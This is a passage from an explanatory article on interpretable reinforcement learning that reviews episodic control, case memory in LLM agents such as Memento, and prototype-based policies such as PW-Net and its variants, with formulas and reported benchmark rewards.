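Somebody supplied the similarities in the corridor example, but an agent that plays video games from the screen has to learn them. Episodic control is a method in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) that scores actions using the results of similar past moments. The first version, from 2016, used a measure of similarity that didn't improve with experience. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) added a neural network that learns the measure from reward.

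The agent keeps a separate memory for each action. It encodes the screen as a latent representation and finds the 50 nearest ones in each action's memory. Each has a value, an estimate of the total reward that followed. The agent averages the 50 values, giving closer memories more weight, and takes the action with the highest average. During training it occasionally takes a random action instead. A memory at distance $d$ has weight $1/(d^2+0.001)$ before the weights are scaled to sum to one, so a memory at distance 0.1 gets about 90 times the weight of one at distance 1.

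This is close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, except that it uses an average instead of a sum. In the corridor, waiting would score −0.2/1.4, or about −0.14, and the detour would score 5. Moving the neutral point shifts every average by the same amount, so it no longer changes the choice. But the detour's score comes from a single case, and it would still be 5 if that case had a similarity of 0.01, whereas the sum would fall to 0.05. Because an action can score high based on a case that barely resembles the current one, an averaging agent's explanation should include how similar the remembered cases were.

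The agent learned quickly. Pritzel and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games, scaling scores so that 100% is human level. After 10 million frames, its median score was 54.6%, compared with 45.4% for the earlier kind of episodic control and 15.7% for DQN, the standard method of the time. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, an improved DQN had overtaken it, 89.0% to 83.3%. Pritzel and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage over earlier episodic control to its learned encoder, which can focus on the few pixels that matter. An encoder trained only to reproduce the screen might focus on the score display instead.

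The agent was designed to learn fast, and its memory would need changes before it could be used to explain choices. In a game with six actions, up to 300 stored moments contribute to one choice, so showing only the nearest one would have the same fault as showing case 1 in the corridor. The memory holds lists of numbers, so someone would also have to save the matching screens. Training also adjusts the lists and values after they are stored. Even a new value is partly a prediction, since it combines the rewards from the next 100 steps with the agent's own estimate of later rewards. An explanation such as "Last time this earned 40 points" could therefore be wrong about the points earned, even though the number 40 was used in the decision.

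Keeping a separate memory for each action works better when there are a few distinct actions, such as the fixed positions of a simple joystick, than when actions vary continuously, such as the pressure on a brake pedal. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that episodic control can't naturally handle continuous actions, because it has to store a return for each combination of state and action. A later method, Continuous Episodic Control, was designed to overcome this limitation. Other researchers have worked on how the agent represents a state. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add meaning to the state's description, on the grounds that human memories of events also draw on prior knowledge.

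### Language models that read old cases

In the newest designs, the language model is the agent. It receives a task in words, plans, and uses tools such as a search engine. A case memory lets it learn from experience without retraining. The program retrieves some old cases and puts them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds.

*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes how the four steps work in an LLM agent. A case contains a problem, a solution, an outcome and background information such as when it happened. The agent retrieves every case whose similarity to the current problem is above a threshold, so unlike a search for the nearest case, retrieval may find none. The agent could then truthfully report that it had no precedent. The language model adapts the retrieved solutions to the current problem. The agent keeps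 a new case only if it is useful enough, judged partly by how novel it is and how well the solution worked. Because the memory is selective, "I have never seen this fail" might only mean that the agent didn't keep the failures.

One of the reviewed systems, DS-Agent, adapts past solutions to new data-science tasks. Another, by Dannenhauer and colleagues, reads the most similar earlier problems and their solutions, then writes a plan as computer code. It made fewer mistakes, such as calling functions in the wrong order, than a model given no examples or the same examples every time. The comparison with fixed examples suggests that choosing similar cases helped, beyond the benefit of having any examples.

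In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that researches questions on the web. A planner, the language model GPT-4.1, breaks the question into smaller tasks, and a second model carries them out with tools. After each question, the agent stores the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. Because the agent stores failures too, a retrieved case may serve as a warning, and "I did this because of that case" could then mean that the agent did the opposite of what it did in that case.

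Memento has two ways of retrieving cases. The first finds the tasks with the most similar wording, using cosine similarity on their latent representations. The second uses a small network that predicts, from past results, how likely each case is to lead to a successful plan. With the second method, the agent chooses a case because of this prediction and can pass over more similar ones, so it would be inaccurate to explain the choice by the case's similarity to the present one. Zhou and colleagues take the highest-scoring cases instead of drawing them at random, partly to make the agent's decisions easier to interpret.

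Without cases, the planner averaged an F1 score of 59.9 across seven sets of questions, where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer. The average rose to 63.6 with one case and 64.5 with four, but was 63.9 with 32. Cases from four of the question sets also improved results on the other three, by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

The evidence that the agent keeps improving as its memory grows is weaker. Over five rounds of the same questions, Memento's accuracy with the predictive network rose from 80.46% to 85.44%. But accuracy also rose without case memory, from 78.65% to 84.47%. Most of the improvement therefore can't be due to the cases, which added about one percentage point by the end.

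### Did the case in the prompt cause the action?

The robot dogs carry out the play they retrieve, and the agent in Neural Episodic Control averages the values it has stored. A language model has no such fixed connection between the case and the action. The case is one part of its prompt and may have no effect on its action. Hatalis and colleagues expect case-based reasoning to make these agents more transparent. That is plausible for retrieval, because the program can log the cases it supplied. They also divide adaptation into selecting, transforming and combining parts of old solutions, but the language model does all of this internally and need not follow those steps.

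Zhou and colleagues' own formula leaves room for a case that does nothing:

$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\,p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s,c)$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is the probability of retrieving case $c$ in state $s$. The second is the probability that the language model then chooses action $a$. Suppose a robot run by a language model retrieves a detour case 70% of the time and a waiting case 30% of the time. If the model takes the detour 90% of the time after reading the first and 40% after reading the second, it takes the detour 75% of the time overall. A second robot whose model takes the detour 75% of the time whichever case it reads has the same overall behaviour. Both robots could say "I took the detour because of this case", but this would be false for the second robot because the case doesn't affect its choice.

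Memento's comparisons with and without cases show that the memory has an effect on average, but they don't identify the cause of any particular plan. The executor scored 48.8 with no planner, cases or tools, so the models already knew many of the answers. A correct answer after reading a case is therefore poor evidence that the case led to it.

It is also unclear how the cases help. Using one case gains 3.7 points, and using four gains 4.6. Perhaps the nearest case contains most of the useful information, or perhaps any successful plan would have helped by showing the planner what a good plan looks like. If so, the case influenced the answer for reasons unrelated to its similarity to the present question.

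Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating a decision many times and changing only the case. They could remove the case, replace it with an unrelated one of the same length, or keep it but change "succeeded" to "failed". If an unrelated case leads to the same plan just as often, the resemblance probably didn't matter. If changing the label changes the plan, the model is at least using the recorded outcome. When the prompt contains several cases, researchers would also need to remove them in groups, because when two cases support the same action, removing only one may not change the decision, as with cases 2 and 3 in the corridor.

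## How can a trained neural network be made to decide through prototypes?

The Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) of Kenny and colleagues starts from an agent that already drives well and replaces only the last step of its calculation. The new step calculates every action from the present state's similarity to a few chosen prototypes, so the agent's decisions must depend on them. A language model, by contrast, can be given a case and produce an answer that doesn't depend on it.

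### Keeping the encoder

The method requires a policy whose last step is a linear layer, which means that the network multiplies the numbers in its latent representation by fixed weights and adds up the results:

$$\pi_{bb}(s) = W f(s) + b$$

Here $\pi_{bb}$ is the black-box policy, $s$ is the state and $f$ is the encoder. For the racing car, the weights $W$ and constants $b$ turn the encoder's list of numbers into steering, gas and braking. In the tasks Vamshi and Yang used, the list usually had about a hundred entries.

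The last layer might set the steering to 0.3 times the first number minus 1.2 times the second, and so on. This formula is easy to read but useless to a passenger, because nobody knows what the first number stands for. PW-Net therefore keeps $f$ unchanged and replaces $W$ and $b$ with comparisons to prototypes.

The prototypes are hand-picked states for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking. The weights that link them to the car's controls are also set by hand, with opposite signs for the two turns.

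The network then computes an action in four steps. First, the encoder produces the latent representation of the present state:

$$z = f(s)$$

Next, a small projection network $h_{ij}$ turns $z$ into a new list of numbers for each prototype, where $i$ is the control and $j$ is one of its prototypes:

$$z_{ij} = h_{ij}(z)$$

Borzillo and colleagues describe each projection as a single linear layer, while the code notes on Ecosyste.ms describe small networks with several layers. The prototype state goes through the same encoder and the same projection, which gives a list $p_{ij}$. PW-Net then takes the distance $d$ between $z_{ij}$ and $p_{ij}$ and converts it into a similarity with a formula borrowed from the bird classifier ProtoPNet:

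$$\text{sim} = \log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Finally, it multiplies each similarity by its hand-set weight and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \sum_j W'_{ij}\,\text{sim}(z_{ij}, p_{ij})$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 4.61. As the distance grows, the score falls towards zero but stays positive, so a prototype can lower a control only if its weight is negative.

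The sum can fall outside the range a control accepts, so a final function adjusts it. Dobravec and Žabkar, who built their own agent on PW-Net's design, describe this step in *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*. For steering, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. For gas and braking, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In a game with separate actions such as "up" and "down", a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

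### Steering through a bend

Suppose the car reaches a bend, and the network compares the bend with one prototype for each direction. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.1 | ln(1.1/0.11) = 2.30 | +1 | +2.30 |
| Turn left | 1 | ln(2/1.01) = 0.68 | −1 | −0.68 |

The contributions add up to 1.62, and tanh(1.62) is about 0.92, so the car steers almost fully to the right. The following explanation comes from the last column, and both of its sentences describe steps in the calculation: "The car is steering right because this bend closely resembles the stored right turn. It also resembles the stored left turn a little, which made the car steer slightly less."

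A contribution's size isn't proportional to its effect on the steering, because the contributions add up before the tanh, which flattens large sums. The left turn's contribution is about 30% as large as the right turn's, but it changed the steering by only 0.06. Without it, the steering would have been tanh(2.30), or 0.98. On its own, the same contribution would have steered the car left at −0.59. A screen that showed only the two contributions would make the left turn look more important than it was, so the screen should also show what the steering would have been without the left turn.

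The car has no prototype for steering straight ahead. It steers straight when the scene's similarities to the two stored turns cancel out. Both similarities could be 3, because the scene shares a lot with both turns, or 0.01, because it resembles neither. The steering is zero either way, so only the similarities show whether the network found a good match.

If braking has only one prototype, with a weight of +1, nothing can cancel it. At a squared distance of 1 from that prototype, the car would brake at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. To get braking down to 0.01, the projection has to put the state at a squared distance of about 100. The explanation for braking is also shorter, since it has a single term and can't include anything that counted against braking.

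For a game with discrete actions, the explanation should mention the action with the second-highest score. If the prototypes give "up" a score of 3.0 and "down" a score of 2.9, the explanation "it resembles the stored state for up" is true but leaves out how close the decision was.

### The stored action is missing from the sum

The stored picture of the right turn provides a point to measure from, and the amount of steering depends on the distances. The formula never uses the action recorded at the prototype, so the car isn't copying what the driver did there, though a reader who sees the picture might assume it is.

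This limits which states make good prototypes. Suppose someone picks a gentle right-hand bend where the original driver steered at 0.6. In that exact state, the car's similarity to the right turn is 4.61. To produce steering of 0.6, the two contributions must add up to about 0.69, so the similarity to the left turn has to be about 3.91, which corresponds to a squared distance of only 0.01. The network could therefore match the driver only by treating a gentle right turn as nearly identical to a left turn, which would make its explanations confusing. With one prototype per direction and weights of +1 and −1, the stored turns should be ones where the driver steered as hard as possible.

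*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used PW-Net's design to schedule a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store, and its prototype states are extreme in the same way. The battery's charging prototype has a weight of +1 and its discharging prototype −1, so the battery's power is the difference between two similarities, as with steering. In the discharging prototype, the electricity price is high, the panels produce very little, and the battery is full, so an operator can see at once why anyone would sell power in that state.

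### Training the projections

Only the projection networks learn. Xiong and colleagues set out the procedure step by step. They first let the original agent act and record each state along with the action it chose. They then feed the recorded states through the new network in batches and compare its actions with the recorded ones. After each batch, they adjust the projections to reduce the difference. For continuous controls such as steering, the quantity to reduce is the squared error:

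$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|a(s) - \pi_{bb}(s)\|^2$$

The prototype states stay the same throughout training, but the network has to keep recomputing each one's list of numbers, $p_{ij}$, because the projection that produces it is still changing. When training ends, the program stores the final lists, and the agent compares new states with those.

Because the encoder already works, this takes little training. Vamshi and Yang used ten passes through the recordings. The agent also doesn't have to learn from rewards again, which would involve more crashes. However, the method requires an already trained agent, a drawback Borzillo and colleagues acknowledge for their own version. By contrast, ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, learns its prototypes while learning the task.

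Another weakness of imitation is that the recordings contain only situations that the original driver got into. If the new network takes a bend slightly too wide, it may end up in a situation it has never practiced. A low error on the recordings therefore doesn't guarantee good driving, and researchers have to let the new network drive and count its rewards.

Xiong and colleagues hope the network will learn a somewhat different policy based on reasoning with prototypes, not an exact copy of the original agent's policy. But their training procedure only reduces the difference between the two. Any difference that remains after training is probably because the prototypes and fixed weights can't express everything the original does, or because the projections haven't finished learning. The resulting policy could still be better than the original, but the training doesn't aim for that.

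### Does the wrapped agent perform as well?

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net on four tasks: Car Racing, the table-tennis game Pong, a two-legged walking robot (BipedalWalker) and a spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander). They report that it performs no worse than black-box models. Vamshi and Yang later compared results on the four tasks. They took PW-Net's rewards in Car Racing and Pong from the original paper and recomputed its rewards in the other two tasks, along with the rewards of the black-box policies.

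| Task | PW-Net | Black-box policy |
|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.72 | 219.56 |
| Pong | 10.72 | 12.07 |
| BipedalWalker | 308.27 | 312.32 |
| Lunar Lander | 216.38 | 214.75 |

PW-Net and the original agent perform practically equally in three of the tasks. PW-Net does a little worse in Pong, where the reward is the difference in points and a game ends when one side has 21. The gap is small but probably real, since it is several times the variation between runs. Borzillo and colleagues found a similar gap, with PW-Net scoring 10.72 and the original 11.94. In their test, PW-Net chose the same action as the original in about 89% of states. Some of the disagreements probably made no difference, because Pong has six actions but the paddle only moves up or down.

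It makes sense to compare PW-Net's rewards with its black box's only within one study, because reported scores for the same black box differ widely. Ecosyste.ms' *Self-Driving Racecar with Proximal Policy Optimization* gives a mean score of about 909 for the trained driver that these studies wrapped, while the studies report about 219. The studies may have ended the runs early or counted the rewards differently.

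The results for energy storage are less reassuring. In three of the four set-ups Xiong and colleagues tested (only the battery, only the hydrogen store, and both stores without running costs), the prototype network earned about as much as the black box. In the fourth and most realistic set-up, with both stores and all their costs, it earned 7.43 and the black box earned 12.42. The result varied a lot between trials, with a standard error of 3.25, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger than 40%. Still, four simulated tasks can't establish "no loss of performance" in general, so it needs to be checked for each new task.

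### What the fixed weights and separate projections buy

The hand-set weights keep each prototype's meaning simple. Xiong and colleagues kept their weights fixed because training could otherwise link one prototype to several unwanted actions. For example, the picture of a left turn might slightly increase the gas and release the brake. The sum would still be correct, but the explanation for accelerating on a straight road would include a picture of a left turn.

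The separate projections let a state match several prototypes in different respects. In the example in the code notes, the car's state is most similar to both "turning left" and "accelerating", and the car does both. If the two prototypes shared a single projection and the state were at a distance of 0.3 from each, the prototypes could be at most 0.6 apart. Any state that matched "turning left" perfectly would then have a similarity of at least 1.30 to "accelerating". With a weight of +1, that is more than full gas, so the car could hardly turn left without accelerating fully. With separate projections, one can respond to the direction of the road and the other to whether the way ahead is clear.

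It is harder to tell how much these choices contribute to performance. Borzillo and colleagues tested a variant of PW-Net with one shared projection, learned prototypes and learned weights. It earned a reward of 112.05 in Car Racing, about half that of the full version. Vamshi and Yang report −10.23 for a variant of the same name with learned prototypes, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of training. In Pong, this kind of variant scored only about two points lower than the full version in both studies.

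The variant changes several things at once, so any of them could have caused the drop. People also don't have to set anything by hand to get a good reward. Borzillo and colleagues' own model also has a shared projection and learns its prototypes and weights. It assigns prototypes to actions differently, and it drives as well as PW-Net. The best argument for the hand-set parts is therefore that people can understand them.

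The variants also show that closer imitation doesn't necessarily improve driving. When Borzillo and colleagues replaced the variant's prototypes with real states every few rounds during training, rather than only at the end, its squared error fell from 343.80 to 2.88, but its reward didn't improve.

### What stays hidden in the encoder

PW-Net makes the last step readable, but the encoder is the same black box as before, so a passenger can't tell which parts of the image made two bends match.

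The match is just as opaque when people can read the state. In the energy example, an operator can compare each of the state's few named quantities, such as the price and the battery's charge, with the prototype's. But the network compares them only after the encoder has mixed them together, so a close match with the charging prototype might depend almost entirely on the price.

When the input consists of images, a single picture may not show everything the encoder received. The Pong agent takes several consecutive frames as its input, and Borzillo and colleagues use four of them to describe each prototype. A single frame would show where the ball is but not where it is going, so two situations could look alike even though the ball was moving in opposite directions.

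The projections make the meaning of "similar" even less certain, because they are trained only to reproduce the original actions. Before any final squeezing, the original steering value is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, which a linear projection can compute exactly. A projection could therefore learn to recover that value and ignore everything else. The distance to the stored right turn would then be the difference between how hard the original policy steers in the two situations. "This bend resembles the stored right turn" would mean only that the original policy would steer about the same in both, which is a nearly circular explanation of the action.

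The performance figures can't rule this out, because a network like that would imitate the original very well. Researchers could check by collecting states where the original steers equally hard but the road looks different, such as a sharp bend and a correction after a skid on a straight. If all of these states are equally similar to the stored right turn, the projection is tracking the steering rather than the bend.

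A projection also can't restore a feature that the encoder left out, and adding prototypes may not help either. Vamshi and Yang, who select prototypes automatically, found that adding more improved the walking robot's reward until it levelled off, while in Pong the reward rose and then fell. They suggest that encoding raw pixels introduces noise, which builds up with each extra prototype, whereas the robot's state already consists of physical quantities such as position and velocity. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in their actions and training, and the experiment didn't vary the noise separately.

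## Where do the prototypes come from?

PW-Net compares every state with a few prototypes, so its explanations depend on which states those are. Kenny and colleagues had people pick them. Other researchers have since learned the prototypes during training, selected them with a separate algorithm, or built agents that learn with prototypes from the start. When these methods work, the agents mostly earn similar rewards, and the methods differ more in how much labour they need and whether people can understand the prototypes.

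### States that people pick

Picking prototypes by hand is easy when a state has only a few parts. In the energy-storage task of Xiong and colleagues, a state consists of the electricity price, the solar output, the levels of the battery and hydrogen tank, and whether each of two hydrogen machines is running. Four prototypes were enough, one each for charging the battery, discharging it, making hydrogen, and turning hydrogen back into electricity.

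Xiong and colleagues compared this design with two automatic methods. One learned its prototypes during training. The other used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters and finds the centre of each, and then took a recorded state to represent each centre. The average rewards were:

| Set-up | Picked by people | k-means | Learned | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
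| Both stores, with costs | 7.43 | −98.36 | −7,737.81 | 12.42 |
| Both stores, without costs | 23.63 | 14.72 | −6,979.15 | 24.44 |
| Battery only | 15.69 | 13.94 | −5,054.70 | 14.70 |
| Hydrogen only | 7.48 | 9.38 | −5,943.58 | 7.66 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that prototypes based on human experience outperform learned ones. But the gap doesn't measure the value of human judgement, because the learned version also differed in using one projection for all its prototypes. Its policy lost thousands of points where the others earned about ten, so it failed to learn the task. Somewhat less typical examples wouldn't explain that failure.

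K-means is a fairer comparison, although that version also learned its last-layer weights. The human-picked prototypes did better in three of the four set-ups, but each method had only five trials. The clearest difference is 23.63 against 14.72, and the k-means lead in the hydrogen-only set-up is well within the variation between trials.

Hand-picking prototypes becomes impractical when nobody can judge the states by looking at them. Vamshi and Yang give the example of HumanoidStandup, in which a simulated body has to stand up. The body has 17 continuous controls, and its state is a long list of numbers. A designer would have to find a typical state for each control, and perhaps two for a joint that can push either way.

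Researchers can choose prototypes with a fixed rule instead of human judgement. To test PW-Net on the walking robot and the lunar lander, Vamshi and Yang defined ideal actions, with one control at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0, and matched each to the closest recorded example. Nobody had to recognize a typical state, so PW-Net's rewards on those tasks aren't evidence that people can pick good prototypes.

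### Learned prototypes, replaced by real states

Borzillo and colleagues call their version of PW-Net Shared-PW-Net. It ties its learned prototypes to real states with ProtoPNet's replacement step, called prototype projection. For a learned vector $p_j$, the step is:

$$p_j \leftarrow \phi(f(s^*)), \qquad s^* = \arg\min_{s \in D} \|\phi(f(s)) - p_j\|$$

$D$ is the set of recorded states, $f$ is the encoder, and $\phi$ is a projection network that all the prototypes share. (The projection network and prototype projection are different things, despite the names.)

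The replacement changes how the agent acts. Suppose the current bend is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a learned right-turn prototype. With the similarity formula from PW-Net and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the similarity score is 2.30. If the prototype is replaced by its nearest real state, and that state is at a squared distance of 1 from the bend, the score drops to 0.68. With a weight of +1 and no other prototypes, the steering would fall from 0.98 to 0.59.

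Borzillo and colleagues therefore project the prototypes repeatedly, starting after ten epochs (passes through the recordings) and then every two epochs, so the rest of the network can adjust. But the training between projections can move a prototype away from its real state again. The picture matches the prototype exactly only if the prototype doesn't change after its last projection.

Shared-PW-Net also has to learn which prototypes belong to which control. Each control has two or three slots, and each slot should end up with one prototype from a common pool. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, can't make an all-or-nothing choice like this. The slot therefore starts with a blend of all the prototypes. It gives prototype $i$ a score $q_i$ and turns the scores into shares:

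$$y_i = \frac{\exp((q_i+\eta_i)/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp((q_m+\eta_m)/\tau)}$$

The random noise $\eta$ makes the network try different assignments. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the slot divides its shares, and it falls from 1 to 0.001 over 30 epochs. Without the noise, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give shares of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first prototype's share is above 0.99. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same control, but different controls may share one. The technique comes from ProtoPool, an image classifier whose classes share prototypes.

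For each control, Borzillo and colleagues collect the states in which the original agent used that control more strongly than average, then cluster them with k-means to get the prototypes' starting values.

They compared the result with PW-Net and its two simpler trainable variants, one of which projects its prototypes only at the end of training, while the other projects them throughout.

| Model | Car Racing reward | Car Racing squared error | Pong reward | Pong actions matching the original |
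|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.08% |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.93% |
| Trainable, projection at the end | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.84% |
| Trainable, projection throughout | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.73% |
| Black box | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |

Borzillo and colleagues attribute Shared-PW-Net's lead over the simpler versions to the soft assignment and the clustered start, and call both fundamental. Their further tests don't support the claim about the clustered start, because Shared-PW-Net still earned 219.05 with six prototypes, two slots per control and random starting values.

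Clustering does make the results more dependable. Across four combinations of prototypes and slots in Car Racing, the clustered versions scored between 219.05 and 219.35, while the random ones scored between 211.48 and 219.05. In Pong, clustering raised the score in two of four combinations and lowered it in the other two. The 13.03 in the table is the best of the eight Pong results, but the lowest, 11.84, is still above PW-Net's 10.72.

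The larger imitation error in Car Racing is harder to interpret. Steering stays between −1 and 1, so its squared error can't exceed 4. If the simpler versions use the same output functions as Shared-PW-Net, an error of 343.80 must come mostly from the gas and brake, whose outputs have no upper limit. The simulator probably limits how far each pedal can be pressed, so an output of 20 may have the same effect as an output of 1. Some of Shared-PW-Net's error of 0.44 could also come from outputs beyond that limit, or from real differences in driving that don't affect the reward.

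Sharing prototypes across controls makes the explanations harder to interpret. In one trained version with six prototypes and three slots per control, Borzillo and colleagues found that steering used two right turns and one left turn. They describe the accelerating prototypes as roads without pronounced curves and the braking prototypes as approaches to a curve. But the left turn is also an accelerating prototype, and both right turns are also braking prototypes. Xiong and colleagues fixed their weights to avoid this kind of mixed meaning. Shared-PW-Net learns its weights, so a passenger would need to see the weight as well as the assignment to know whether the left turn increases or reduces the gas.

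### Real states selected in advance

Vamshi and Yang think learned prototypes do poorly because training has to find them and optimize the agent's behaviour at the same time. Their method first selects one recorded state for each class of action, then trains an ordinary PW-Net with those states fixed. Because the prototypes are real states from the start, the method doesn't have to replace them later and risk changing the wrapper's policy.

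The method requires a class for every recorded state. In Pong, the class is the action the agent chose. In Car Racing, the agent sets several controls at once, so Vamshi and Yang use the strongest of accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right. A state in which the car brakes at 0.5 and steers left at 0.6 counts only as a left turn.

A small network then converts each latent representation into a list of 50 numbers. Each class gets a proxy, a point in this 50-dimensional space that starts at a random position and later indicates which state to select. Training reduces a combination of two quantities, called losses.

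The first is a metric-learning loss, which arranges the space so that distance reflects class. It pulls states towards their own class's proxy and pushes them away from the others:

$$L_{PA}=\frac{1}{|Q_+|}\sum_{q\in Q_+}\log\Big(1+\sum_{z\in Z_q^+}e^{\alpha(d(z,q)-\epsilon)}\Big)+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log\Big(1+\sum_{z\in Z_q^-}e^{-\alpha(d(z,q)-\epsilon)}\Big)$$

Here $d(z,q)$ is the distance between state $z$ and proxy $q$. $Z_q^+$ contains the states in the proxy's class and $Z_q^-$ the rest. $Q$ is the set of proxies, and $Q_+$ contains those with at least one state of their class in the current batch. The margin $\epsilon$ sets how close is close enough. (The paper prints the two exponents with the opposite signs, which would push states away from their own proxy. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the version above.)

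The exponentials concentrate training on the worst cases. When the sharpness $\alpha$ is 10, a state that is 0.5 further from its proxy than another state gets about 150 times as strong a pull.

The second loss preserves local geometry. Vamshi and Yang assume that the states lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, and that small pieces of it are almost flat. Two hairpins on a mountain road can be close in a straight line but far apart by road, and the method tries to respect that kind of difference. It fits flat, three-dimensional pieces to groups of neighbouring states. For any two states, it measures how far one lies off the other's piece, $o$, and how far apart they are along it, $p$:

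$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

It averages this similarity over both directions to get $s$, then trains the network to place the two states at a distance of $2(1-s)$. With exponents of 4 and 0.5, two states one unit apart along a piece have a similarity of 0.71 and a target distance of 0.59. If they are one unit apart off the piece, the similarity is 0.06 and the target distance 1.88.

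After 200 epochs, the program selects the recorded state nearest to each proxy. The process takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours with parallel computation. A person would be faster at choosing four pictures of a racetrack, so the method makes more sense for a task like HumanoidStandup.

Vamshi and Yang tested it on six tasks, including Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards:

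| Task | Selected states | PW-Net | k-means | Learned prototypes | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 | 220.72 | −1.56 | −10.23 | 219.56 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.10 | 308.27 | −105.68 | 197.85 | 312.32 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 | 216.38 | −423.41 | 131.01 | 214.75 |
| Pong | 14.96 | 10.72 | −19.47 | 8.64 | 12.07 |
| HumanoidStandup | 75,112.60 | 74,980.37 | – | – | 74,930.50 |
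| Acrobot | −83.12 | −84.67 | – | – | −85.54 |

The selected states matched or beat PW-Net's prototypes in every test, but the gain was large only in Pong, where the new policy also beat the agent it was imitating. Vamshi and Yang suggest that good prototypes can help a policy generalize better than the original. That may be right, but one game is weak evidence for it.

The results also weaken the case for such an elaborate selection. Vamshi and Yang used class averages for PW-Net in HumanoidStandup and Acrobot, and the rewards were practically the same as with the selected states, even though they argue that class averages make poor prototypes because outliers distort them and averaging hides variety within a class.

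This makes the k-means failures puzzling too, since k-means with a single cluster finds the average of the class. K-means also worked reasonably well in three of the four energy set-ups. Something other than the position of the prototypes probably caused the very low scores, perhaps the way that version set its last-layer weights.

Reward also doesn't measure whether people find a prototype to be a good example. In Car Racing, people rated the hand-picked states slightly higher for every action except accelerating, where the two sets were rated about equally.

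### Agents that learn with prototypes from the start

All the methods so far need a trained black-box agent to imitate. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) argues against imitation because a copy can drift into states missing from the recordings it learned from. A simple policy may also need a different strategy, such as crawling instead of running, which it won't discover by copying an agent that runs.

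Their agent learns from reward. A neural network still estimates how well things are going during training, but the policy that chooses the actions consists of "experts", each of which is a prototype state with an action attached. The policy compares the present state $s$ with each prototype $s_i$ directly, without an encoder:

$$w_i = c_i\, e^{-\tau\|s-s_i\|^2}, \qquad \mu(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

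Here $m_i$ is the prototype's action, $c_i$ is its learned weight, and $\tau$ now sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result $\mu$ is the average action, and the agent varies randomly around it while exploring. Unlike in PW-Net, each prototype's action is part of the sum, so "this state calls for this action" describes the calculation. But training adjusts that action, so it may differ from what the agent originally did in that state.

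The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero. Suppose a joint has two prototypes, with actions 0.8 and −0.4 and $w$ values of 3 and 1. The joint's action is (2.4 − 0.4)/5 = 0.4. In an unfamiliar state, the $w$ values might be 0.03 and 0.01, and the action drops to about 0.02. Without the default, the action would be 0.5 in both states, so it would not show that the second state resembled neither prototype.

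Akrour and colleagues allow only states the agent has encountered as prototypes. Gradient descent can't jump from one recorded state to another, so training alternates between adjusting the actions and weights by gradient descent and trying random swaps of prototypes. These swaps are more likely to remove prototypes the agent rarely uses and to add states far from the existing ones. The algorithm rejects any swap that would change the policy too much at once.

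The program scores the candidates by taking each visited state's closeness to its nearest prototype and subtracting its average closeness to its nearest three. Closeness values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5, while three values of 0.9 give zero. The score therefore favours spread-out prototypes, so that each state has one clear match.

The agent was tested on seven control tasks against two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, both with neural-network policies. With the most prototypes tried in each task, it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. It learned to make a four-legged robot walk with only ten prototypes. That policy has 378 adjustable numbers, 280 of which describe the prototype states, compared with 6,544 in the neural network. With a two-legged walker, the agent learned only to keep its balance, even with 40 prototypes.

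Akrour and colleagues also tested whether it was worth requiring prototypes to be real states, by letting PPO and TRPO move them freely by gradient descent. At first neither learned to walk, but with a constraint that kept them exploring for longer, at least one of the two beat the swapping method on each of the four walking tasks compared. However, the prototypes included bodies that passed through themselves or stood at unnatural angles, and the researchers couldn't relate the prototypes to how the robot moved. This is the most direct evidence that using real states makes prototypes easier to understand but can reduce performance. They didn't test learning prototypes freely and then projecting them onto real states, as Shared-PW-Net does.

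Interpretable policies also often require a more complicated algorithm and more computing resources, according to a project report published by HKHLR, a supercomputing network in the German state of Hesse.

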